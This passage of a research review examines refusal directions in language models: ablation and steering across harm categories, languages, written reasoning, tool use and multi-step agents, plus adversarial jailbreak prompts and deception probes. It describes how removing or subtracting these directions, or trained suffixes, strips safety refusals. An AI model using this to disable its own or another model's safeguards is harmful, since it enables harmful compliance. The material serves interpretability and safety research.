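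It may be possible to separately remove some of what differs between categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, ablating the features most aligned with a category's direction selectively reduced refusals in that category.

### The same requests in 14 languages

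Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a refusal direction transfers, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated the English prompts used by Arditi and colleagues into 13 languages, including German, Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in one language and tested it on 572 harmful prompts in each of the 14 languages. They translated the model's responses into English where necessary, then used a classifier to judge whether the model had complied.

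In models from four families, ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the model normally refused. Wang and colleagues also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts to test whether English was special. In all three models used for this test, ablating any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages where the model normally refused. The directions were also roughly parallel.

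Translation keeps the content of the requests fixed, so this test isolates the effect of language. It doesn't show whether the direction would work equally well on requests that Thai or Korean speakers would write. The researchers also dropped harmful prompts that the model leaned towards answering from each language's extraction set, which may have made the directions more alike.

Yoruba was the exception. Even without intervention, Gemma-2-9B refused only 43% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and ablating the English direction lowered this to 13%. That is a drop of only 30 percentage points, but it eliminated 70% of the refusals. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages.

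### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in that study that was clearly low-resource, meaning that it has little text and few tools for training and testing models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how ablating the English direction changed refusal rates, which are calculated from the reported compliance rates.

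| Language | Refused before | Refused after | Effect in points | Share of refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 0.2% | 95 | about 100% |
| Belarusian | 75.3% | 0.2% | 75 | about 100% |
| Bashkir | 12.1% | 2.3% | 10 | 81% |
| Tajik | 8.0% | 0.9% | 7 | 89% |

The effect in points is more than ten times as large in English as in Tajik, but the shares are fairly close. The English direction therefore accounts for most refusals in all four languages, including the two in which the model rarely refuses. The Tajik share is less certain because it is based on few refusals, about 46 if the test set has the usual 572 prompts.

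Adding the English direction showed the opposite pattern. It lowered compliance with harmful requests by 49 points in Tajik and 47 in Bashkir, but by only 23 in Belarusian, where the model complied less to begin with. Testing only ablation would have made the direction seem almost irrelevant in Tajik.

Transfer the other way was much worse. The Belarusian direction removed 93% of English refusals, but the Tajik direction removed 30% and the Bashkir direction 1%. Ablating the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts raised the refusal rate from 12.1% to 27.8%. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with weak safety behaviour do not reliably change refusal on any target. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of Belarusian refusals, but it fits Bashkir well.

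The choice of layer may explain part of the failure. The main comparison used layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The two aligned better at layers 35 to 40, so a direction from those layers might have worked. All of these results come from one model and machine-translated prompts, which Ivanova checked through related languages rather than with native speakers.

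The model rarely refuses in these languages, even though the English direction still works in them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because models often fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly outside English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that this can't be the whole explanation. They tested three models in 23 languages. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts was 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

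Aziz and colleagues then measured how far each activation extended along a direction computed from ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one in more than 85% of random pairings. But in low-resource languages harmful prompts scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though these languages needed more of it and some prompts still got an answer. A model can therefore use nearly the same direction in two languages and still refuse at very different rates.

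### Political and safety refusals

Some models developed in China refuse or deflect questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested whether these political refusals share a direction with safety refusals. The political direction came from 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched controls, and the safety direction came from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Increasing the number of safety pairs from 8 to 120 greatly changed the cosine similarity between the two directions.

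| Model | With 8 safety pairs | With 120 safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B, layer 6 | −0.11 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, middle layers | 0.14 to 0.45 | at most 0.06 |

With 8 pairs, political and safety refusals seemed to share a direction in Yi but not in GLM. With 120 pairs, they seemed to share one in GLM but not in Yi. Frank attributes the 8-pair results to noise and recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs to compare directions.

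Sample size alone probably doesn't explain such large changes. When Frank repeatedly drew 8 pairs at random from the larger set, the interval for the cosine was 0.10 wide in Yi and 0.50 in GLM, but the estimates had moved by 0.77 and 1.04. The original 8 pairs probably also differed in kind from the larger set. They covered cybersecurity, violence and social engineering, while the larger set added fraud, drugs, misinformation and 60 requests from a standard benchmark.

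The result for GLM remained uncertain even with 120 safety pairs, because the political direction also depends on the questions used to extract it. When Frank recomputed that direction from a broader set of political questions, the cosine at layer 6 fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Adding pairs reduces sampling error but doesn't determine which political questions the direction should represent.

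Frank's intervention results also depended on the prompts. In Qwen3-8B, intervening on a direction extracted from questions about Tiananmen cut refusals of such questions from about 100% to zero. Intervening on a direction extracted from eight political topics lowered refusals on the whole set of topics only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, a relative reduction of 22%. The two tests used different extraction and evaluation sets, so it is unclear which change caused the difference. Testing both directions on both evaluation sets would help separate the two effects.

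These interventions were also stronger than ordinary ablation. Frank multiplied the component to be subtracted by a strength $\alpha$, at one layer at a time:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 is ordinary ablation, and an $\alpha$ of 2 reverses the component's sign. Most refusals in Qwen3-8B persisted at an $\alpha$ of 2 and stopped only at 8, where the component has the opposite sign and seven times its original size. This shows that a large change along the direction can stop refusals, but not that the direction normally accounts for all of them.

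Counting refusals can also miss much of the censorship. Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, but an automated judge gave its answers the highest possible score for following the party's narrative. An ablation experiment that counts refusals would therefore show no effect on these questions.

### Several directions can mediate the same refusals

The category and language studies mostly computed directions by subtracting averages, which gives one vector per extraction set. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for vectors by their effects. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve a score. A vector scored better if ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and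 ablating it barely changed the answers to harmless requests.

They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A region has the form of a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

In a refusal cone, the vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights should also mediate refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating vectors from the larger cones was less reliable, especially in small models, where many sampled vectors had weak effects. Still, two vectors with a cosine of zero can both control refusal in the same model.

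Perpendicular vectors can still depend on each other, because ablating one in an early layer can change what later layers compute and so weaken the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found this between a difference-in-means direction and a perpendicular one from their search. They therefore looked for pairs that were more strictly independent, meaning that ablating either vector left the activations' cosine similarity with the other almost unchanged at every layer they tracked.

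Researchers found several independent directions, although each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four together outperformed ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions have partly different effects.

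It is less clear how much the model relies on each of these directions with ordinary requests, because the search can return any vector that has the desired effect. All the searches also used the same target answers, which came from runs steered or ablated with the difference-in-means direction. However, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that input text can affect one of the independent directions. Suffixes trained to suppress that direction reduced its presence in the activations and made the model answer 36% of harmful requests.

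A direction can therefore work in many languages without being the only route to refusal in any of them. A low cosine between directions from two extraction sets doesn't show that the model uses separate mechanisms to refuse the two kinds of request, because the vectors may lie in the same cone and have similar effects. Two directions can also account for some of the same refusals. If ablating each one alone removes 80% of refusals, the two sets of removed refusals must share at least 60% of all refusals.

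Ablating both directions together shows how much they overlap. In Gemma, 45% of refusals on requests that treat the model as a person survived ablation of the safety direction alone. Ablating the direction found on those requests as well would show whether the remaining refusals depend on it.

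## Do long conversations, reasoning and tools change the estimate?

In the experiments described so far, the model usually received one short message and the researchers scored its reply. People also make harmful requests in the middle of long conversations, to models that reason in writing before they answer, and to agents that can send emails or delete files. A refusal direction could have a larger or smaller effect in each of these settings. With conversations and reasoning, researchers also have to choose how to handle the text the model has already written before it answers.

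### Text the model has already written

A language model writes one token at a time and reads its own output as part of its input. An intervention that changes an early token can therefore change everything that follows, even if the researchers later switch it off.

Suppose a user asks a model for a forged prescription, then asks again in different words two turns later. If researchers ablate the refusal direction from the start, the model may have already complied once when it replies to the second request. If they ablate it only at the last turn, the model has already refused once. Both experiments measure the effect on the second reply, but the first also includes any effect that ablation has through the earlier reply.

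Let $C(s,h)$ be the share of requests that the model answers. Here $s$ shows whether the intervention is on (1) or off (0) while the model writes its answer, and $h$ shows whether it was on while the model wrote the earlier text. This gives three effects:

$$\text{total} = C(1,1) - C(0,0), \qquad \text{direct} = C(1,0) - C(0,0), \qquad \text{through the text} = C(0,1) - C(0,0)$$

A longer context also has more positions to intervene on. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so if researchers edit only the newest message, unedited activations from earlier in the conversation can still influence it. Editing every position prevents this, but it changes thousands of activations instead of a few dozen and may do more incidental damage. To interpret an effect measured in a long conversation, readers need to know which positions the researchers edited and whether the model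 regenerated its earlier replies.

### Written reasoning as a second route

The clearest measurements of these effects come from Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026). In *Beyond a Single Direction*, they studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a refusal direction from 100 harmful requests that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones. They then steered the model away from refusing by subtracting a multiple of this direction at every token in one layer. They tested this on 100 other harmful requests that the model normally refuses.

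| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | Written under steering | 94% |
| Off | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Steering has a total effect of 94 percentage points, of which 39 are direct and 48, about half the total, go through the written reasoning. The remaining 7 points are an interaction, probably too small to distinguish from zero with 100 prompts. For the same direction and requests, an experimenter would report 39 points if they kept the original reasoning and 94 if they let the model write new reasoning.

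This is a mediation analysis with steering as the treatment and the reasoning as the mediator. It doesn't measure how much of the model's ordinary refusal depends on the direction, because Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the direction rather than ablating it.

Steering worked better with no reasoning (70%) than with the original reasoning (39%). Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. That is plausible, but they don't report a run without reasoning or steering. The model might answer some harmful requests because it can't reason about them first, and steering would then account for less than 70 points. The results also varied by layer, and the 39% is the best result over the layers tested. If the other figures are also best results, but from different layers, the division into direct and indirect effects is only approximate.

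The experiment shows that the reasoning as a whole affects the answer, but not which parts of it do. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out. They did not test whether deleting those objections would make the model comply. They also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

Refusals are harder to count in this model too. In a check on 50 hand-labelled responses, a list of stock refusal phrases matched only 36% of the refusals. Yang and colleagues instead used a safety classifier, which identified 84% of them.

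### Steering and detection over several turns

The multi-turn studies measure steering or detection, and none of them measures how far a refusal direction mediates refusal.

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and a second model that played the user. Each of their ten scenarios set two values against each other, such as independence and security. They pushed the assistant towards one value with a system prompt or a steering vector, each either fixed or adapted during the conversation. The simulated user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one. After each turn, the researchers ran the model on the conversation again without steering. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) then scored how much more strongly the activations expressed one value than the other.

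Some large early effects soon faded. When a system prompt instructed Qwen3-14B to favour independence and the user favoured security, the score was 2.10 after the first turn, then fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the second turn and stayed there. A one-turn test would have greatly overstated the effect in the rest of the conversation.

The effects of steering vectors reverted less than those of system prompts, but steering could make the text incoherent. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards the value of security, it repeated itself in loops, and a judge model's coherence score for its text dropped from about 93 to 28 out of 100. When the assistant's and user's values conflicted, the value that the model favoured without steering prevailed in 39 of 48 cases.

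A falling score doesn't always mean that steering is wearing off, because the score can also fall in an unsteered conversation. The effect of steering at turn $t$ is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta_t = A_t^{\text{steered}} - A_t^{\text{unsteered}}$$

Here $A_t$ is the probe's score at that turn. When a steering vector and the user both pushed Qwen3-14B towards independence, $A_t$ fell by 1.11 between the first and last turns. With the same kind of user and no steering, it fell by 0.70. The effect of steering therefore fell by 0.41, and most of the decline in $A_t$ would have happened without steering.

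Liscio and colleagues did not check the probe against human judgements of the conversations, so these numbers may not match what a reader would notice in the replies.

*DIAL* (2026) tests a more flexible kind of steering. It trains a small network that reads an instruction, such as one to write like Shakespeare, and calculates a separate edit for each token. If an activation already extends far enough in the direction of the edit, the network doesn't change it. An instruction given once tends to lose its effect as a conversation grows, and the paper reports that its method has an advantage in long conversations, although it trained the network only on single replies. The effect of the edits could still shrink over a conversation while remaining larger than that of the instruction. The result is also weak evidence about steering with a fixed direction, which can't adjust to each token.

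The evidence most directly about refusal comes from *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that steers a model only when a gate detects activity related to refusal. At each layer, the gate computes the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and a refusal direction. It fires when the average across all layers is above zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate fired on 93.0% of 200 harmful prompts sent alone, and on 89.5% when the prompts followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply.

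The difference is only seven prompts, so one earlier exchange barely weakened the signal. But this test measured detection, and Kwon and colleagues did not ablate the direction in the two-turn setting, so the model might still have refused without it.

There is therefore very little direct evidence about long, natural conversations. None of these studies removes a fixed refusal direction at different points in real conversations and counts the refusals. A test could insert the same harmful request after 1, 10 and 50 turns of real conversations, then run the model with and without ablating the direction. This would measure the direct effect of ablation at each length, with the earlier replies held fixed.

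The total effect is harder to measure in real conversations. If ablation changes an early reply, the user's next message no longer fits, because the user wrote it in response to the original reply. Researchers would need new messages from a person or a simulated user, and the estimate would then depend on how that user reacts.

### The same requests in chat and with tools

The evidence on tools is more direct. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, five versions of the same harmful requests. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that call tools. The researchers turned off the models' written reasoning where possible. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models.

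| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| System prompt describes an agent, but no tools are available | 96.3% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| Tools available, but the model must answer in prose | 55.1% | 71.5% | 87.1% |
| The same, with a system prompt that also encourages tool calls | 39.5% | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| Tools available, and the model must use them | 9.6% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

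Refusal fell in all eight models between the first and last versions, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. Describing the model as an agent made little consistent difference. Giving it tools lowered refusal even when the instructions still asked for prose. This step alone produced 35% to 88% of the final drop with the system prompt that encourages tool calls, and 23% to 62% with the milder system prompt.

A smaller test used 250 scenarios in which the models were asked to disclose someone's private information. Refusal again fell in every model, by 4.4 to 99.2 points, although the smallest drop could be due to chance.

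Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured refusal. In chat, a judge model read the response, while with tools, a program checked whether the model had called the relevant one. The chat models also refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless requests from the same benchmark, by the criterion used for harmful ones (calculated from the reported breakdown). Some refusals in chat may therefore have occurred because the models were asked to carry out tasks without tools. These problems are unlikely to explain a drop as large as Llama-3.1-8B's.

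The drop also limits how much ablation can lower refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest possible reduction is 94.1 points in chat, but only 9.6 points when the model has to use tools.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

One possible explanation for the drop is that the tools distract the model from the harm in the request. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction for chat and another for tool use, each from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A harmful tool request scored higher along the chat direction than a harmless one in 76% to 91% of random pairings, depending on the model. The model therefore still represented harm in tool requests, though somewhat differently than in chat. The chat and tool directions had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71, while directions computed from separate halves of the same type of request had similarities of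 at least 0.94.

The main change seems to come after the model has recognised the harm. At the same score along the harm direction, models refused requests in chat but often complied when they had to use tools. The gap was largest for the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, where refusal was 43 to 98 points lower with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that models need to perceive more harm to refuse a tool request than a chat request.

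However, equal scores don't necessarily mean equal perceived harm. Switching from chat to tools moved the activations along the harm direction about as much as along a typical random direction. Some of the apparent change in the threshold could come from this general shift.

The researchers also looked for neurons that contributed more to the harm score in one version than in the other, and ablated them by setting them to their average value on harmless requests. In all seven dense models, ablating the neurons chosen for chat lowered the chat harm score more than ablating those chosen for tools did, and the reverse held for the tool score. This pattern was consistent when they ablated at least 800 neurons, but not when they ablated attention heads. It did not appear in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its parts.

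This is good evidence that partly different neurons support the harm signal in the two settings. But the experiment measured the harm score in the last layer, not whether the model refused, so it doesn't show that the neurons mediate refusal.

### Ablating one direction in both settings

Rodríguez and colleagues tested refusal by removing one direction at increasing strengths, using the scaled ablation that Frank used on political refusals. They used only requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and excluded Llama-3.1-8B because it refused so few tool requests. In every model where refusal broke down in both settings, it broke down at a lower strength with tools. In chat, models often kept refusing at every strength that left them able to carry out harmless tasks.

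The researchers call this result only suggestive because the direction may suit one setting better than the other, and it probably does. They computed it from harmful requests that the models refused and ones that they answered. Most of the models answered almost none in chat, so the answered examples must have come mainly from the tool version. The researchers subtracted each setting's average activation first, but that doesn't make up for the missing chat examples. In the founding study by Arditi and colleagues, ordinary ablation removed most refusals in chat, so a direction computed from chat prompts might have reversed the order.

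The models may also have started closer to answering when they had tools. The researchers could check this by measuring the shift in logits with and without tools.

Agents usually work through a task in several steps, while these experiments scored a single response. Rodríguez and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step tests and found that refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with neither consistently higher. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5% of requests in the single-step test and 31.6% in the multi-step one. The comparison is rough because the prompts and tools also differed, and it covers only behaviour. It gives some reason to trust single-step refusal rates for most of these models, but it doesn't show that ablation would have the same effect after several steps.

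### From proposed tool calls to completed tasks

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) mainly studied transfer between languages, model sizes and levels of numerical precision, but they also tested an intervention over several steps. They applied directions computed from isolated tool calls, which the models proposed but nobody executed, while the models carried out whole tasks in simulated environments.

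They computed each direction from how often a prompt led to an unsafe tool call. For one language, it is proportional to

$$d \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})\,A(x_i)$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is the activation at the end of prompt $x_i$, $z_i$ is the share of four sampled responses that were unsafe, and $\bar{z}$ is the average share. Prompts with above-average and below-average unsafe shares contribute to the direction with opposite signs. The unsafe shares in this experiment came from a compressed copy of each model. The researchers then added the direction to make unsafe calls more common, or subtracted it to make them rarer.

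| Model | Intended change | Unsafe tasks before | Unsafe tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | More unsafe calls | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | More unsafe calls | 33.3% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fewer unsafe calls | 59.5% | 41.5% |

These three effects on 400 tasks remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the effects of trying to make Llama's calls less safe and Ministral's safer did not.

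The isolated tests poorly predicted the size of the effect in the simulated environments. In the isolated tests, when Bonás and colleagues computed similar directions from prompts in a single language and tested them in that language, unsafe calls rose by about 24 points in Llama and only about 6 in Ministral. In the simulated environments, Ministral had a clear increase of 18 points and Llama had no clear increase. Both the tasks and the number of steps differed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of acting over several steps from the effect of new content.

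The study also doesn't compare chat with tool use, since it computed and tested its directions only on tool calls. It doesn't measure mediation either, because it steered the models and did not ablate the directions. To measure mediation, researchers would have to ablate the direction while the agent works and compare the result with ablation on isolated calls for the same tasks.

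## What changes when prompts are built to provoke or defeat the behaviour?

Researchers sometimes choose prompts by how the model responds to them. Adversarial prompts are harmful requests reworked until the model stops refusing. They are included because refusal fails on them, so an effect measured on them is a poor guide to the effect on the average prompt. Instructed prompts produce the behaviour under study, such as lying, by telling the model to do it, so a direction computed from them may represent the instruction rather than the behaviour.

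### Average and worst cases

The mediation effect is the average of the per-prompt effects $\Delta(u)$. Adversarial testing looks instead for the smallest effect on any prompt in some allowed set $U$:

$$\mathrm{Worst}(U) = \min_{u \in U} \Delta(u)$$

Suppose ablating a direction stops refusal on 990 of 1,000 requests and does nothing on the other 10. The average effect is 0.99 and the worst case is 0. The average is right for predicting the effect on ordinary traffic. Someone who builds a safeguard on the direction also needs the worst case, because an adversary can look for those 10 requests and send only those.

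In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three known circuits: the names circuit, the circuit for completing a range of years, and one that predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. They measured the KL divergence between each circuit's output and the full model's, which is 0 when both give the same probabilities for the next token. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs.

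| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst pairs for the names circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Components outside the circuit may become active on such sentences. The test of the names circuit was probably harsher than the usual one, because the corrupted sentence could differ from the clean one in its object and place as well as its names. The years circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's even on the ten worst pairs.

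Random sampling can bound a high percentile. The chance that 59 random prompts all fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%, so the largest of 59 values is an upper bound on that percentile about 95% of the time. A closer bound on the 95th percentile takes 1,282 prompts, and a closer bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236. But an adversary searches for failures instead of sampling at random, and can find failures much rarer than one in a thousand.

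### Luck in the selection

Choosing prompts by their outcome also selects for chance results. Chat models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts half the time, and a researcher runs each prompt once and keeps the 50 or so that the model answered. The refusal rate on these prompts was 0% in that run but will be about 50% in the next, so an ablation that did nothing would seem to raise refusal by about 50 percentage points if it were tested in the second run.

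Keeping only the prompts that the model refused produces the opposite error, and an ablation that has no effect would seem to remove half of the refusals. Several experiments in earlier sections kept only refused requests, so they could overstate their effects if the replies were sampled. A simple fix is to run the unmodified model again on the selected prompts and use that run as the baseline.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took a similar precaution. They collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts from 150 models with 1 billion parameters. They used half of a model's responses to select the tenth of prompts that most often defeated it, then scored the model on the other half.

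They also found that an adversarial set is partly specific to the model used to select it. When two models shared the same initial training run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, their failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984. Repeating the initial training on the same data with a new random seed lowered the correlation to 0.811. Still, a model from another run on the same data failed only about 7% less often on the first model's most damaging tenth of prompts.

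### Harmfulness without refusal

A model might answer an adversarial prompt because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or it might represent the request as harmful and still not refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these cases apart in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed template text that follows it.

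At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered lay near the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay near the other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. Differences in mean activation at the two tokens gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

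Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Refusal rates alone therefore couldn't distinguish the two directions, so Zhao and colleagues followed each request by asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good causal evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that harmfulness drives ordinary refusals in every model, since the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in Qwen2 and Llama 2.

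Zhao and colleagues scored how closely activations on adversarial prompts resembled those on harmful requests and those on refused requests. The refusal score generally fell, but the harmfulness score stayed high on some prompts. One kind of adversarial prompt sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of prompt lowered the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B, another lowered the harmfulness signal, and a third lowered both. With the second kind, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, so a weak refusal signal can't explain every failure to refuse.

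Harm can also stay readable in a model's activations while refusal falls, even without an adversary. Rodríguez and colleagues found this when they gave models tools. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports the same for requests in some languages with little training data.

### A direction that still works but goes unused

Let $c(u)$ be the component of the activation along the refusal direction on prompt $u$. Suppose that each unit of it raises $z$, the logit of refusing minus the logit of answering, by $k$:

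$$z(u) = b(u) + k\,c(u)$$

Ablation lowers $z$ by $k\,c(u)$, which depends on the prompt, while adding $\alpha$ units of the direction always raises it by $k\alpha$.

In an invented example, $k = 1$ and $b = -3$. A plain request has a component of 8, so $z = 5$ and the model refuses. Ablation lowers $z$ to −3, and the model answers. An adversarial version of the request has a component of 1, so $z = -2$ and the model answers both before and after ablation. The measured effect on refusal is therefore 1 for the plain request and 0 for the adversarial one. But because $k$ is still 1, adding 7 units to the adversarial version's component raises $z$ to 5 and brings back the refusal.

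Ablating a direction can only remove refusals that would otherwise occur, so a study that uses only prompts the model already answers will find that the direction doesn't mediate refusal, even if it does on other prompts.

There is evidence that the refusal direction keeps its effect under adversarial prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, amplified a refusal direction whenever a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. In Falcon-Mamba, a model that uses a running state instead of attention, this cut the share of unsafe answers to one kind of adversarial prompt from 98% to 5%. Adversarial prompts can also leave refusal directions only partly suppressed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tracked several refusal directions in a specially trained Llama 3 8B and found that adversarial prompts reduced the activations' similarity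 to five of them by 10% to 58%.

However, Arditi and colleagues found that a large enough push along the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. Restoring refusal this way therefore shows that the direction can cause refusal, but not that a weak signal caused the model's failure to refuse. A better test would run the adversarial prompt with the component along this direction set to its value on the plain version of the same request. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 plain requests and 10 of their adversarial versions, and resetting the component raises refusals of the adversarial versions to 70. The weakened signal would then account for 60 of the 85 lost refusals, or 71%. The rewording is the treatment in this test, so the result is a mediation effect, meaning the part of the rewording's effect on refusal that passes through the component.

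### Reading a feature and changing a behaviour

Bosco and Srinivasan's detector had its own direction, which detected harm well but did not control refusal when they amplified it. Decoding means reading a property from the activations, while mediation means that the behaviour depends on them. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

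The best direction for reading can differ from the best one for steering because a probe benefits from avoiding noise. The standard discriminant probe is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations of the two groups and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within them. Take a two-dimensional example in which the means differ by 2 on the first axis and 1 on the second, with variances of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation. The probe is proportional to (0.5, 4), so it reads almost entirely from the second axis. If later layers respond only to the first axis, one unit of steering along the probe moves the activation by about 0.12 where it matters. One unit along the difference in means moves it by 0.89.

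In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between these two in three models, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means than the best directions for probing. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. Much of the information an ordinary probe uses therefore seems to have little influence on the output.

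### Probes that detect the instruction

Models rarely lie in response to an honest user's request, so researchers often instruct them to lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 models factual questions under system prompts that requested either honest or deliberately false answers. Probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly, but in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer.

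The probe did equally well whether or not the model had lied. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it had not. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probe therefore detects that the model is under an instruction to deceive, not whether it deceived. Kumar notes that the probe could still be detecting an internal intention to deceive, which the experiment can't distinguish from the wording of the prompt.

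The same probes' average AUROC dropped to 0.485 when Kumar asked the largest model to answer in a different style, such as a pirate's or a robot's. Probes whose training data also included four of the eight styles scored 0.983 on the other four, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the drop. But the broader training data explains only part of the recovery, because the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on those other four.

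### When two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can fail while the information remains. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Labelling the ally prompts by truth or by prescribed answer therefore produces exactly the same probe, and nothing in the data can settle which of the two it reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the labels are opposites, so the scores of this one probe must add up to 1:

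$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

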